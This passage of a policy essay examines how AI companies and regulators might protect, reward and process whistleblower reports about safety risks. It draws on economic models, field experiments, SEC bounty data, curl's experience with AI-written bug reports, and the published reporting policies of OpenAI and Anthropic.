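Confidentiality lets a reviewer interview the reporter and assess the basis for her claims, but she has to trust whoever receives her report. Transformer notes that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company if a whistleblower sued.

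Anonymity removes the need for that trust but can weaken a later retaliation claim. If the company fires an anonymous reporter, it can say it did not know she had reported anything. She can prepare for this by leaving a dated copy of her report with a lawyer, although she would still have to show that her managers had guessed it was hers.

Two-way anonymous messaging lets an investigator question a reporter without learning her name. She files her report on a website, which gives her a case number and a password. The investigator posts questions there, and she logs in later to answer them. SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates to people who use their internal channels, so a channel that accepts anonymous reports needs a system like this.

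Even if the system hides a reporter's name, what she knows can identify her. Suppose one of the six people with access to the engineer's logs was on leave when the test stopped. A manager who reads the report has five suspects, each with a 20 percent chance of being the author. If two of them joined the team after that week, the chance rises to a third for each of the other three. The engineer has also asked the head of testing about the missing days, which makes her by far the most likely author.

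An employee should therefore be able to use the anonymous channel before she asks her colleagues questions. To limit what the company reveals, a reviewer can remove details that point to one person, and an investigator can ask for the logs of several tests instead of only the one in the report. The website should run outside the company's network, since a work computer may record who visited it.

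Anonymous messaging also works only if the reporter returns to check for messages, and NAVEX's data suggest that most do not. The form should therefore collect the essential facts at the start, such as which test the report concerns and where a reviewer could verify it. It could also give the reporter a date to check back for questions.

### Giving reporters cover

Even a perfectly anonymous report can expose its author if an investigation follows. When a company investigates only after a report, a manager who sees an investigator arrive knows that somebody reported him. If only one employee knew about the problem, he also knows who reported it. He can tell that employee in advance that she will lose her job if an investigator ever comes.

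In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel mathematically analysed a manager's threat to punish employees who report. They found that an authority that reacts too strongly to reports can end up receiving none, because the manager can infer from each intervention whom to punish. The authority gets more information if it sometimes intervenes without a report. A threatened employee then risks punishment even if she keeps quiet, so reporting adds less to her risk. Carrying out the threat also does more harm to the manager, who will sometimes lose a useful employee who reported nothing.

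Suppose a company has 100 launches a year, and 10 of them have a hidden problem. On each of those 10 teams, one engineer knows about the problem, and her manager threatens to dismiss her if an investigator arrives. She believes the threat and will report only if doing so raises her chance of dismissal by no more than 50 percentage points.

| What the company investigates | Problems found | Investigations that find nothing |
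|---|---|---|
| Every report and nothing else | 0 | 0 |
| Every report, and half of the launches without one | 10 | 45 |
| 75% of reports, and 25% of the launches without one | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 55 launches at random, with no reports | 5.5 | 49.5 |

Under the first policy, a report raises the engineer's chance of dismissal from zero to 100 percent, so all 10 engineers keep quiet. Under the second, an investigator would have come half the time even without a report, so reporting raises that chance by only 50 percentage points, and all 10 engineers report. The second policy also leads to 45 investigations that find nothing. Random checks alone would use the same number of investigations but find only about half as many problems.

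The third policy also limits the added risk to 50 points and needs far fewer investigations, but it ignores a quarter of the true reports. A company could hardly defend this policy if one of the ignored reports concerned a possible biological weapon.

For serious dangers, it is better to investigate every report and reduce the work needed to hide which checks a report prompted. For example, the company could collect test logs from every team before every launch. A reviewer who has received a report about one team would read that team's logs closely and skim the others, and the team's manager would see only a routine request. The company has to start collecting logs before the first report arrives, or the first request will expose the reporter.

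A field experiment supports the idea that people are more willing to report when they can plausibly deny having done so. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer about harassment by their supervisors. The survey covered 2,245 workers, according to VoxDev, a site on development economics. The researchers asked some workers directly. For others, they automatically recorded a random share of the answers as complaints, whatever the workers had said, so anyone whose answer leaked could blame the software.

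| Workers who reported | Asked directly | Given cover |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | About 5.9% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | About 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | About 14.4% |

The figures for workers with cover exclude the artificial complaints. Researchers can subtract these because they know how often the software creates them. If the software automatically records 20 percent of answers as complaints, and a share r of workers complain truthfully, the total share of complaints is 0.2 + 0.8r. If that total is 24.7 percent, r is about 5.9 percent.

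The researchers also tried to reassure the workers by building rapport before asking the questions and by leaving out information that identified a worker's team. Neither method increased reporting, according to a later summary of the study by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues. The workers may have doubted that omitting a team name would protect them.

The method suits common problems better than rare ones. Suppose an AI company asks 200 employees whether they know of a safety test that ended early, and 3 do. With 20 percent automatic complaints, the company would expect about 42 complaints, compared with 40 if nobody knew of one. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the company would have to follow up all 42 complaints to find the real ones. Software also can't invent a convincing technical report, so the company has to protect people who write warnings the other way,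 by also checking teams that nobody has reported.

### What a court can do

If confidentiality fails, an employee may have to go to court. Retaliation is hard to prove because the employer controls most of the evidence about its motives. California partly solves this by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. LawAI notes that SB 53 extends this rule to covered employees who report catastrophic risks, and that the rule also protects anyone who reports a breach of SB 53.

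The rule matters most in cases with two plausible explanations, such as Beiermeister's. It might not help her, though, because the reports that California protects may not include opposition to erotic content.

Damages can repay lost wages but may come years later, and a court may struggle to value unvested stock in a private company. An injunction, a court order to stop or undo retaliation, can come much sooner. It could let an employee keep her job, and perhaps her visa, while the case continues. Damages are still useful because a judge may refuse an early injunction when the evidence is unclear.

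These remedies are weaker if the employee has signed away her right to a public trial. Many employment contracts include a clause that sends disputes to a private arbitrator, so colleagues and other companies don't learn how a judge would apply the law. Meta used such a clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, to stop her promoting a critical book about the company. The federal AI whistleblower proposals would ban clauses, signed before a dispute arises, that force employees into arbitration.

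California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $10,000 about every 11 minutes. LawAI concludes that such a fine will not deter these companies, but that a lawsuit by the employee might. A company ordered to compensate an employee for lost stock could easily owe her hundreds of times the fine.

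Evidence from finance suggests that legal protection alone may change little. Dyck and colleagues found that, among frauds exposed by outsiders or individual employees, the share exposed by employees fell from 18 to 13 percent after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The number of employees speaking up may not have fallen, because auditors exposed far more frauds than before and so reduced everyone else's share, but there was no sign of a surge. The researchers suggest that protecting an employee's current job does little about hostile colleagues or missed promotions, and is useless if the company goes bankrupt.

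AI companies can reduce some of these harms themselves. They could promise that an employee who reports a concern will keep vesting stock while they investigate it, and require someone outside her line of management to approve any dismissal, demotion or poor review for a year or two afterwards. That person would catch quieter forms of retaliation that an employee might never take to court.

### Poor performers and deliberate lies

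The experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues showed that easy protection can tempt poor performers to file false reports. A reversed burden of proof could add to the temptation, because a manager with good but undocumented reasons to dismiss someone may be unable to prove them.

The best answer is to keep dated records of performance before anyone files a report. If a manager recorded missed deadlines in March and the employee filed a report in June, the company can show that the problem came first. A reviewer should be more suspicious if the criticism begins in July. A company with poor records will probably keep some weak employees longer than it would like, but paying an unnecessary salary does far less harm than missing a warning of a catastrophe.

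Some protections give nobody a reason to invent a report. People who lose their jobs can claim unemployment benefits, for example, whether or not they have reported anything. An AI company could let every departing employee keep all vested stock and part of the next instalment due to vest, except in cases of serious misconduct. Employees who report would then have less to lose, and poor performers would gain nothing by reporting.

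A company that punishes deliberate lies will sometimes punish honest people by mistake. Suppose 100 reports in a year turn out to be wrong, and 2 of them are lies. If investigators correctly identify both lies but mistake 2 percent of the honest errors for lies, the company will punish about as many honest people as liars. Staff who hear about those cases will reasonably conclude that they could be punished for an honest mistake.

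A company should never punish someone just because it could not confirm their report. It should require direct evidence of a lie, such as a forged log or a message in which the reporter admits making up the claim. It should finish the safety investigation before considering whether the reporter lied, and leave that decision to someone the report did not accuse. The policy should also say plainly that the company will not punish people for honest mistakes or incomplete evidence, or for disliking the person they report, since an employee with a grudge may still be right about the danger.

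## Deciding whether to pay for reports

Protection reduces what an employee can lose by reporting, but it gives her nothing to gain. Some authorities therefore also pay bounties for useful information. A bounty can make up for losses that protection fails to prevent, but it can also attract people who have little information and want the money.

### How bounties work

In the United States, a bounty is usually a share of what the government recovers. The SEC pays 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in a case with sanctions above $1 million. If the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30 percent. It may pay less if the whistleblower waited too long to report, took part in the wrongdoing, interfered with the company's own reporting system or gave little help.

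Someone who brings a successful qui tam suit under the False Claims Act receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the Justice Department joins the suit, and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. In August 2024 the department began a pilot programme that rewards reports of several kinds of corporate crime. It pays up to 30 percent of forfeited assets when the forfeiture is at least $1 million, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ's Much-Anticipated Corporate Whistleblower Pilot Program Is Off to the Races* (2024). The department has sole discretion over each pilot award, so whistleblowers can't count on receiving one.

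All three programmes pay only for successful tips, which discourages weak ones. If, for example, preparing a tip takes $5,000 worth of someone's time and a successful tip earns $100,000, filing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 5 percent. Lawyers also screen out weak tips. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) points out that many American lawyers take about 30 percent of an award and nothing if the client loses, so they are unlikely to accept a case they expect to fail.

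The first filter weakens when filing takes almost no effort. If software can write a tip for $5, filing is worthwhile whenever its chance of success exceeds one in 20,000. The agency still has to read each tip, and Nyreröd and Spagnolo estimate, very roughly, that the SEC spends $2,263 on each one. If only one tip in 20,000 succeeded, the SEC would spend about $45 million per success.

### When a lie becomes profitable

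Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, worked out when a bounty would tempt people to lie. In their model, an employee knows whether her company has broken the law and decides whether to accuse it. If a court convicts the company, she receives a reward, R. If the court acquits it, she receives a sanction, S, for making a false accusation. Her employer retaliates in either case, causing her a loss, D.

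Courts make mistakes, so let t be the chance that a true accusation succeeds and u the chance that an invented one does. On average, the employee gains

true report: t × R − (1 − t) × S − D

invented report: u × R − (1 − u) × S − D

The bounty works as intended if people stand to gain from reporting real offences but not from reporting invented ones.

Suppose that courts uphold 70 percent of true accusations and 10 percent of invented ones, and that the sanction is $100,000. Retaliation costs $200,000, the same as the expected loss for the engineer who noticed the shortened test.

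| Reward | Average gain from a true report | Average gain from an invented report |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | −$90,000 | −$270,000 |
| $500,000 | +$120,000 | −$240,000 |
| $5 million | +$3.27 million | +$210,000 |

Honest employees keep quiet at the smallest reward because reporting would leave them worse off. At $500,000, reporting is worthwhile for honest employees but not for liars. At $5 million, the one lie in ten that succeeds pays enough to make lying profitable, and the authority would have to raise the sanction to about $333,000 to remove the temptation. Few employees could pay a fine much larger than that, which is why Buccirossi and colleagues argue that programmes with large rewards need criminal penalties for lying.

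Severe retaliation makes this harder because honest employees need a larger reward, while some liars are leaving anyway and have nothing to fear from their employer. Even a $1 million reward makes lying profitable for someone who faces no retaliation, unless the sanction is at least $111,000. Better protection from retaliation lets an authority offer smaller rewards and still hear from honest people.

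More accurate courts always make it easier to set a reward that attracts honest reports but not invented ones. With the figures above, any reward between about $330,000 and $2.9 million works. If courts upheld only 60 percent of true accusations and 20 percent of invented ones, the range would shrink to between $400,000 and $1.4 million. If courts did no better than chance, no reward would work. Before offering large rewards, an AI regulator should therefore have investigators who can judge technical claims.

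Like the laboratory experiment on easy protection, the model assumes that the employee knows the truth. But payment on results is worth least to someone with an early, uncertain warning. If the engineer is only 20 percent sure that the shortened test left a real danger, her report has about a 22 percent chance of success. With a $500,000 reward, she would lose an average of $168,000 by reporting, and she would still lose $90,000 if the authority never punished honest mistakes.

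### What happened when rewards rose

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested the effect of rewards by studying three US appeals-court rulings that increased what whistleblowers could expect from False Claims Act suits. Each ruling applied only in certain states, so the researchers could compare courts there with courts elsewhere, using 5,138 suits filed between 1994 and 2012.

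After the rulings, the affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits. An average court received about three a year, so the increase was roughly one extra suit every five years. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating each suit. The share of suits it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 percent. If the larger rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, both shares should have fallen.

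Dey and colleagues conclude that the additional money brought in valuable information, but the rulings may have changed the outcomes directly. The first, in 1994, ended the department's power to veto settlements in suits it had not joined, which could lead to more settlements even if the accusations were no better. The researchers also acknowledge that the department may have joined more suits to prevent collusive deals. The study is better evidence that the money didn't attract a flood of worthless claims than that it improved the quality of claims.

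It also shows how uncertain a bounty is. Fewer than one in five suits settled, and successful whistleblowers waited an average of four years for the money. The expected reward was about $140,000, calculated by multiplying the chance of a settlement, the average settlement and the whistleblower's usual share. That was about three years' pay for many of the employees in the study, but it would replace less than 5 percent of the $3 million in stock that a well-paid AI researcher might lose.

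Nyreröd and Spagnolo's review of the wider evidence is favourable. They estimate that the average tip to the SEC leads to about $60,000 in sanctions, many times what it costs to process, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They also describe a study of four frauds against Medicare, the American health programme for older people. The study found that exposing the frauds deterred later false billing worth an average of 6.7 times the settlements. A similar deterrent effect in AI would be valuable, because a company might complete a test if it expected its staff to report a shortened one.

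The review finds little or no evidence that rewards lead people to fabricate claims. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because agencies rarely count fabrications and the review cites an advocacy group for whistleblowers on this point. Spagnolo helped write both the review and the model, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

### Refusals and smaller awards at the SEC

Some of the waste in a bounty programme arises after a case has ended. When the SEC announces a large penalty, anyone can apply for a share, including people whose tips had nothing to do with the case. In fiscal 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and refused 275. It can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims, and that year it barred five people. The rule applies to award claims, not tips, so someone who sends thousands of useless tips but never asks for money would not break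 it.

The SEC has been refusing whistleblower awards in a larger share of its decisions. According to Law360's *Evaluating the SEC's Rising Whistleblower Denial Rate* (2025), refusals made up 58 percent of award decisions in 2022, 75 percent in 2023, 67 percent in 2024 and 83 percent in 2025 as of 4 September (84 refusals and 17 awards). The article suggests that the SEC may have become stricter or may be trying to discourage frivolous claims.

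Some refusals to pay are purely procedural. In May 2025 the SEC refused to pay whistleblowers because they had taken their information to the press before sending it to the agency. An AI employee who spoke to a journalist first could lose a reward the same way, even if her warning was accurate.

The total paid also fell, from $255 million in fiscal 2024 to $60 million in 2025. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise, suggests closer scrutiny of claims as one explanation. Closer scrutiny should mainly reduce the number of winners, but that number barely changed. The average award fell from about $5.4 million to about $1.3 million, partly because 2024 included one exceptionally large case. The SEC cannot lower a whistleblower's percentage of the penalties merely because the award would be large, so smaller penalties in the underlying cases are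 a likelier cause.

The value of a bounty depends on decisions the reporter cannot foresee. Debevoise writes that the current administration has generally reduced enforcement and given whistleblower awards less emphasis. An employee who reports today may not learn for years whether the authority will seek a penalty, how large it will be, and whether she qualifies for a share.

### Whether employees still tell the company first

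Most of the evidence suggests that bounties don't encourage employees to go straight to the government, though companies often object that they do. Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite figures showing that 83 percent of SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 113 of 126 people in a review of qui tam suits. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2019), Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos found that only about half had done so in a larger group of suits. Employees were less likely to report internally at poorly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate.

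The 2021 study is more useful for judging the effect of money. When rewards rose, the share of employees who had reported internally did not measurably fall. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so a large effect is unlikely. However, the study includes only people who eventually sued, so it cannot show whether a larger reward led someone to sue who would otherwise have let the company fix the problem.

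Buccirossi and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that an internal report gives a guilty company the chance to buy an employee's silence. Suppose a company has a 70 percent chance of being convicted and fined $10 million, so it expects to lose $7 million. An employee entitled to 30 percent of the fine expects $2.1 million, so a secret payment of $4 million would leave both better off. The researchers conclude that a programme should not require people to report internally first, or even make it easier for them to do so.

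The first conclusion is sound for AI, but the second is not. An internal report may be the only way to stop a launch that is three days away, and most companies will not respond to one with a bribe. A regulator can instead let an employee report internally without losing her claim to a reward.

Under the Justice Department's pilot, an employee who tells her company first can still qualify for an award if she informs the department within 120 days. Her internal report may also increase the award, according to a department document. The company has the same 120 days to report itself. If it does, and meets the department's other conditions, prosecutors will presume that they should not charge it, even if the employee reached them first. For example, if she reported internally on 1 March, both would have until 29 June.

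In practice the company may have less time, because, as Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Launches Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (2024) points out, it must come forward before the department contacts it. Debevoise warns that this may lead the company and its employees to race each other to report, and that some employees will skip the internal channel because the department rewards only information it does not already have. The 120-day protection should reduce that risk for employees who know about it.

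The rule gives companies a strong reason to take internal reports seriously, but it suits crimes that have already happened. A company could release a dangerous model during the four months it has to report itself and still meet the deadline. An AI version could keep the long period for the employee's claim but require the company to report much sooner, before the model launches. It would also need to offer another incentive to companies that have broken no law, since they gain nothing from a promise not to prosecute.

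### Reports that take no effort to write

Software projects have the clearest evidence of what happens when AI writes reports. Many pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. Curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and many other devices, paid them too. During 2025 and early 2026, its maintainers received more and more worthless reports written with AI, which its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, called "slop".

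Paying only for correct reports did not keep out machine-written ones. Suppose a bounty is $1,000, a machine-written report costs $1 to produce, and a volunteer needs an hour to check it. Someone who sends 2,000 reports makes a profit if three are right, while volunteers spend 2,000 hours checking.

LWN, a news site about free software, reports that Stenberg first tried gentler remedies. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough. curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026.

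The worthless reports then largely disappeared, but the total number did not fall. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. About 15 to 16 percent described a confirmed vulnerability, a share at least as high as in 2024, and many more identified a lesser fault. Nearly all the reporters had used AI. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that by late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

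Ending the bounty probably helped, but it may not have been the main cause of the improvement. The AI tools were getting better at the same time, and curl had also changed the website where it took reports. When Stenberg informally asked other projects, more than two dozen said they were seeing the same trend, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. This suggests that better tools explain much of curl's improvement.

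The new reports are useful, but even good reports can overwhelm a project that doesn't have enough people to make the repairs. If 15 percent of some 365 reports a year are right, curl has about 55 vulnerabilities to fix, close to the 50 that Stenberg expected to publish in 2026. Stenberg told the project's mailing list that 18 reports arrived on one day in May, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier. He wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release planned for 14 October would fix 22 vulnerabilities.

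An AI company's internal channel is less exposed than curl because only the company's workers can use it, and one who sent 20 baseless reports would soon attract attention. A regulator's public channel lacks these limits. It is not known how many machine-written tips government agencies have already received, and the SEC's report for 2025 gives no figure.

Neither kind of channel should reject a report because its author used AI. An engineer might use it to search thousands of log entries, or to write clearly in a second language. But a long, fluent and technical report no longer shows that its author worked hard on it or knows much. A reviewer should give more weight to details that an outsider could not guess, such as the name of an internal test and the time it stopped. A regulator that pays bounties could also limit how many reports one person may have awaiting review, with an exception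 for urgent dangers.

### Paying when there is no penalty

A share of the penalty is a poor basis for paying people who report AI dangers, because there is often no penalty to share. Even the largest penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is only $1 million, so a 30 percent share would give a reporter at most $300,000. That penalty would also not meet the SEC's condition that sanctions exceed $1 million.

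Tying awards to penalties can also encourage people to report late. If the engineer reports the shortened test before launch and the company completes it, there may be no breach, and so no penalty from which to pay her. She might earn more by waiting until the company had released the model with a misleading safety statement. In finance, waiting is risky because a colleague may report first and the SEC can reduce awards for unreasonable delay, as it did with eight awards in fiscal 2025. A colleague is less likely to report first when only six people have seen the evidence, and neither deterrent helps if the harm cannot be undone.

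An AI company or regulator could instead pay a fixed award, pay only for verified findings, cover reporters' legal costs and lost income, or pay nothing. The table below compares these options for two people. The first is the engineer, who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real and expects to lose $200,000 by reporting it. The second has already found a new job and invents a report for money. Investigators confirm 70 percent of true reports and 10 percent of false ones, and the table leaves out any penalty for lying.

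| Payment | Average gain for the engineer | Average gain for the liar |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$200,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 for any confirmed report | −$178,000 | +$10,000 |
| $1 million for a confirmed grave danger | +$20,000 | +$100,000 |
| 80 percent of income lost through retaliation | −$40,000 | $0 |

**A fixed award** is simple and lets everyone know in advance what a confirmed report will earn. It needs no penalty and gives nobody a reason to exaggerate the harm. But an award small enough to avoid encouraging false alarms may be too small to motivate useful reports. Nyreröd and Spagnolo argue that low awards attract people who have poor information and little to lose, while those with the best information stay silent. South Korea's competition authority raised its maximum award from $19,000 in 2002 to $2.8 million in 2012, after lower awards had produced less reporting than it hoped.

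Very small awards may even reduce reporting. In one experiment that Nyreröd and Spagnolo describe, people who felt no strong moral duty to report were slightly less willing to do so for $1,000 than for nothing, but more willing for $1 million. A token payment can make reporting seem like badly paid work rather than a moral act. An AI company that wants to thank reporters would do better to credit those who want it than to give them gift cards.

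**Payment for verified findings** can be based on the facts a person uncovers and how serious the danger is, whether or not anyone broke the law. The engineer could earn part of an award once investigators confirmed that the test had stopped early and that the person approving the launch did not know this, even if no disaster followed. This is the only option in the table that leaves her better off for reporting, but it also gives people the most to gain by lying. Investigators who can check the logs should be deceived far less often than one time in ten, so large awards are safest for claims that can be checked this way.

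Someone outside the company should decide whether a report is verified, since every award would be an admission that the company's safety work had failed. The rules must also cover people whose job is to find dangers. A tester who can earn awards might hold back a finding to sell it, but barring testers would exclude some of the best-informed staff. One solution is to make testers eligible only after they have reported a danger to their managers and waited a short, fixed time without an adequate response.

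A budget or a levy on AI companies would have to fund the rewards, because an unfunded promise will not persuade anyone to risk a career. Nyreröd and Spagnolo note that when Congress created a reward programme for reports of money laundering at the start of 2021, it made the awards depend on annual funding and included none in the bill.

**No payment** is the right starting point for ordinary internal reports. Many employees will report a danger because they want it fixed, and curl still receives hundreds of useful reports a year without paying for them. Paying for each internal report could turn a question to the head of testing into a claim for money. A reporter with no financial interest is also harder to discredit. The drawback is that the engineer bears the whole $200,000 loss.

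**Legal-cost and income support** reduces that loss without offering a prize. It would probably bring in real warnings, given the evidence that more generous unemployment benefits led to more safety complaints and more confirmed violations. The engineer would still lose $40,000 on average, but she may accept that to prevent a serious danger. The liar with a new job would gain nothing. Someone who was about to be dismissed anyway could still file a report to claim the money, so the fund should check whether the reporter had reasonable grounds and whether retaliation probably caused the loss.

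Support can also help people who raise early warnings, because it need not depend on whether the danger proves real. It could begin with a few hours of independent legal advice before an employee reports anything, which might also persuade her not to file a weak claim. If she loses her job after reporting, the fund should start paying within weeks, because she will have rent and legal fees to pay. The company should not run the fund, because she would then have to seek help from the people who dismissed her.

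## Receiving, sorting and investigating reports inside the company

A company needs a procedure for handling the reports it receives, whether or not anyone pays for them. Somebody has to ask for the facts, acknowledge the report, keep it away from people with a conflict of interest and decide how urgent it is. A technical reviewer then checks the claims, sometimes with temporary safeguards in place. Finally, somebody makes a decision, tells the reporter and hears any appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic have published parts of their procedures, which differ considerably.

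### OpenAI's separate track for safety concerns

Under its January 2026 policy, OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns separately. Misconduct means a breach of law or company policy, such as fraud or harassment. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm its customers, other people or society. Employees can report either kind anonymously through the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline managed by the compliance team. OpenAI introduced the hotline in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026).

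OpenAI follows the usual steps when investigating reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. The reporter normally receives an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, the company may contact them again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has punished them for reporting.

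When OpenAI receives a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They may conclude that the right people are already handling the matter, or they can take it to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

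A good argument for this approach is that many safety concerns are disagreements between honest colleagues, and formal interviews would make people defensive about questions they should discuss openly. The approach also suits part of the report by the engineer who noticed the shortened test, since she wants to know whether the person approving the launch knew the test had stopped after five days.

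However, nobody can judge whether a decision-maker had enough information without establishing the facts. If the testing team tells Compliance that the missing nine days were unnecessary, and nobody checks the logs, Compliance could wrongly conclude that the approver was well informed.

The choice of track also depends on whether a breach was intentional, which the reporter often cannot know. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for managing severe risks, as an example of a safety concern. The engineer does not know whether somebody stopped the test deliberately. Under SB 53, breaching the framework also breaks the law, and OpenAI classes lawbreaking as misconduct. Her report could therefore reasonably go down either track.

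The choice of track matters because the two-day and 30-day targets apply only to the misconduct track. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended but sets no deadline. It would be better to open both tracks when a report might belong to either.

### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its own policy

Anthropic's published channel lets staff report suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names. Anthropic first published its procedure for these reports in December 2025, revised it internally in February 2026 and released the new version on 24 March.

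The revision added an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. This could prevent many false alarms, because the engineer could ask whether a five-day test met the policy without accusing anyone. But a warning could be lost if somebody answers with a vague reassurance and keeps no record. A company that separates questions from reports should log both, and turn a question into a report if nobody answers it with evidence within a day or two.

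Anthropic has also changed who receives reports. In December, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the RSP, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies. Reports about that officer went to Anthropic's president. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, from July 2026, staff can instead choose at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

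This is an improvement, but the officer also approves decisions to develop and release models. A report that a test was inadequate could therefore reach the person who relied on that test to approve a release. Anthropic should treat such a report as one about the officer's conduct, even if the reporter accuses only the testing team.

Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly and document its findings. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, confirmed or not, so directors can ask why the company closed so many. If it confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, it tells the board promptly and may also tell the public.

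The main weakness is scope, because Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. That framework covers risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, while the RSP's current thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. An employee who discovers that the company skipped a promised cyberattack test may have found a breach of the framework but not of the RSP. AIWI noted in December that other policies, not public at the time, cover other kinds of wrongdoing.

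Anthropic employees also have an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for safety concerns. They can use the forum to raise concerns about things that break no rule, but Anthropic describes only the RSP channel as anonymous.

### What California requires of the process

California's SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel and to tell each reporter every month how the investigation is going and what the company has done in response. They must also share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

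If a report accuses an officer or director, the company has no duty to share it with that person. This is weaker than a conflict check, because the text does not expressly forbid the company from showing the report to the accused. The exception also does not cover a head of testing who is not an officer.

| | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, safety concern | Anthropic, RSP breach | SB 53 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
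| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What happens | Investigation | Check on who is deciding and what they know | Investigation | "Reasonable internal process" |
| News for the reporter | Usually within 30 days | When the review ends | No interval set in the RSP | Every month |
| News for the board | Audit Committee in serious cases | Safety committee where appropriate | Every quarter, on all reports | Every quarter |

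The nonprofit AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report can rely only on what she has read.

SB 53 requires updates on an "investigation", whereas OpenAI describes its review of safety concerns as less formal. A company might technically comply with the law by sending a monthly message saying the matter is still under discussion. As LawAI notes, the law does not define a reasonable process, and employees might not trust one run by company lawyers or by an executive they want to report.

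Quarterly reports help directors notice a pattern, such as five complaints about shortened tests, but they come too late to stop a launch three days away. A channel that meets only the legal minimum could still miss the engineer's warning.

Other companies have disclosed less. In January 2026 AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not published their policies, although it had written a month earlier that some had released fragments. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private. The institute judged Meta's policy much easier to find than Google's. It did not rate Microsoft. Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework lets employees raise AI concerns through the company's general reporting channels, anonymously if they wish.

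### Taking in a report

A company first has to choose what to ask. A form that asks for a broken law turns away people like the engineer, while an empty box produces reports that nobody can follow up. She could answer these questions in ten minutes:

- What did you see, and when?
- Which model, test or system does it concern?
- Did you see it yourself, or did somebody tell you?
- Where could a reviewer check it?
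- What harm do you fear, and how soon could it happen?
- What have you been unable to find out?
- Who should not see this report?

Every question on the reporting form should be optional. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague, so a reviewer should ask for missing details before closing it. The questions are probably too hard or too revealing if many people abandon the form, and too general if reviewers close many reports as vague.

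The channel must also work. For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted the integrity hotlines of nearly 250 companies with inquiries about possible misconduct. About a fifth had some obstacle to reporting, such as a phone line or email address that did not work. Such faults could block an employee's warning even if the company's written policy was excellent. Soltes studied companies in general, but a broken phone line would be just as harmful at an AI lab. Somebody outside the hotline team should send a test message every month.

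The company should automatically acknowledge each report at once, giving a case number and the date of the next message. A person should reply to urgent reports the same day, because with a target of two business days, a company could receive a report on Friday evening, launch on Monday, and still meet the target by replying after the launch. If reporters send the same message twice or ask a colleague whether anyone reads the form, that is a sign that acknowledgement is failing.

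Next, before anyone circulates the report, the company should check for conflicts of interest. It should exclude the people the report accuses, their managers and whoever approved the decision in question. It cannot exclude everyone with a financial interest, because nearly everyone at an AI company owns stock and gains from a successful launch. But it can at least assign the report to someone who took no part in the decision and whose boss took no part either.

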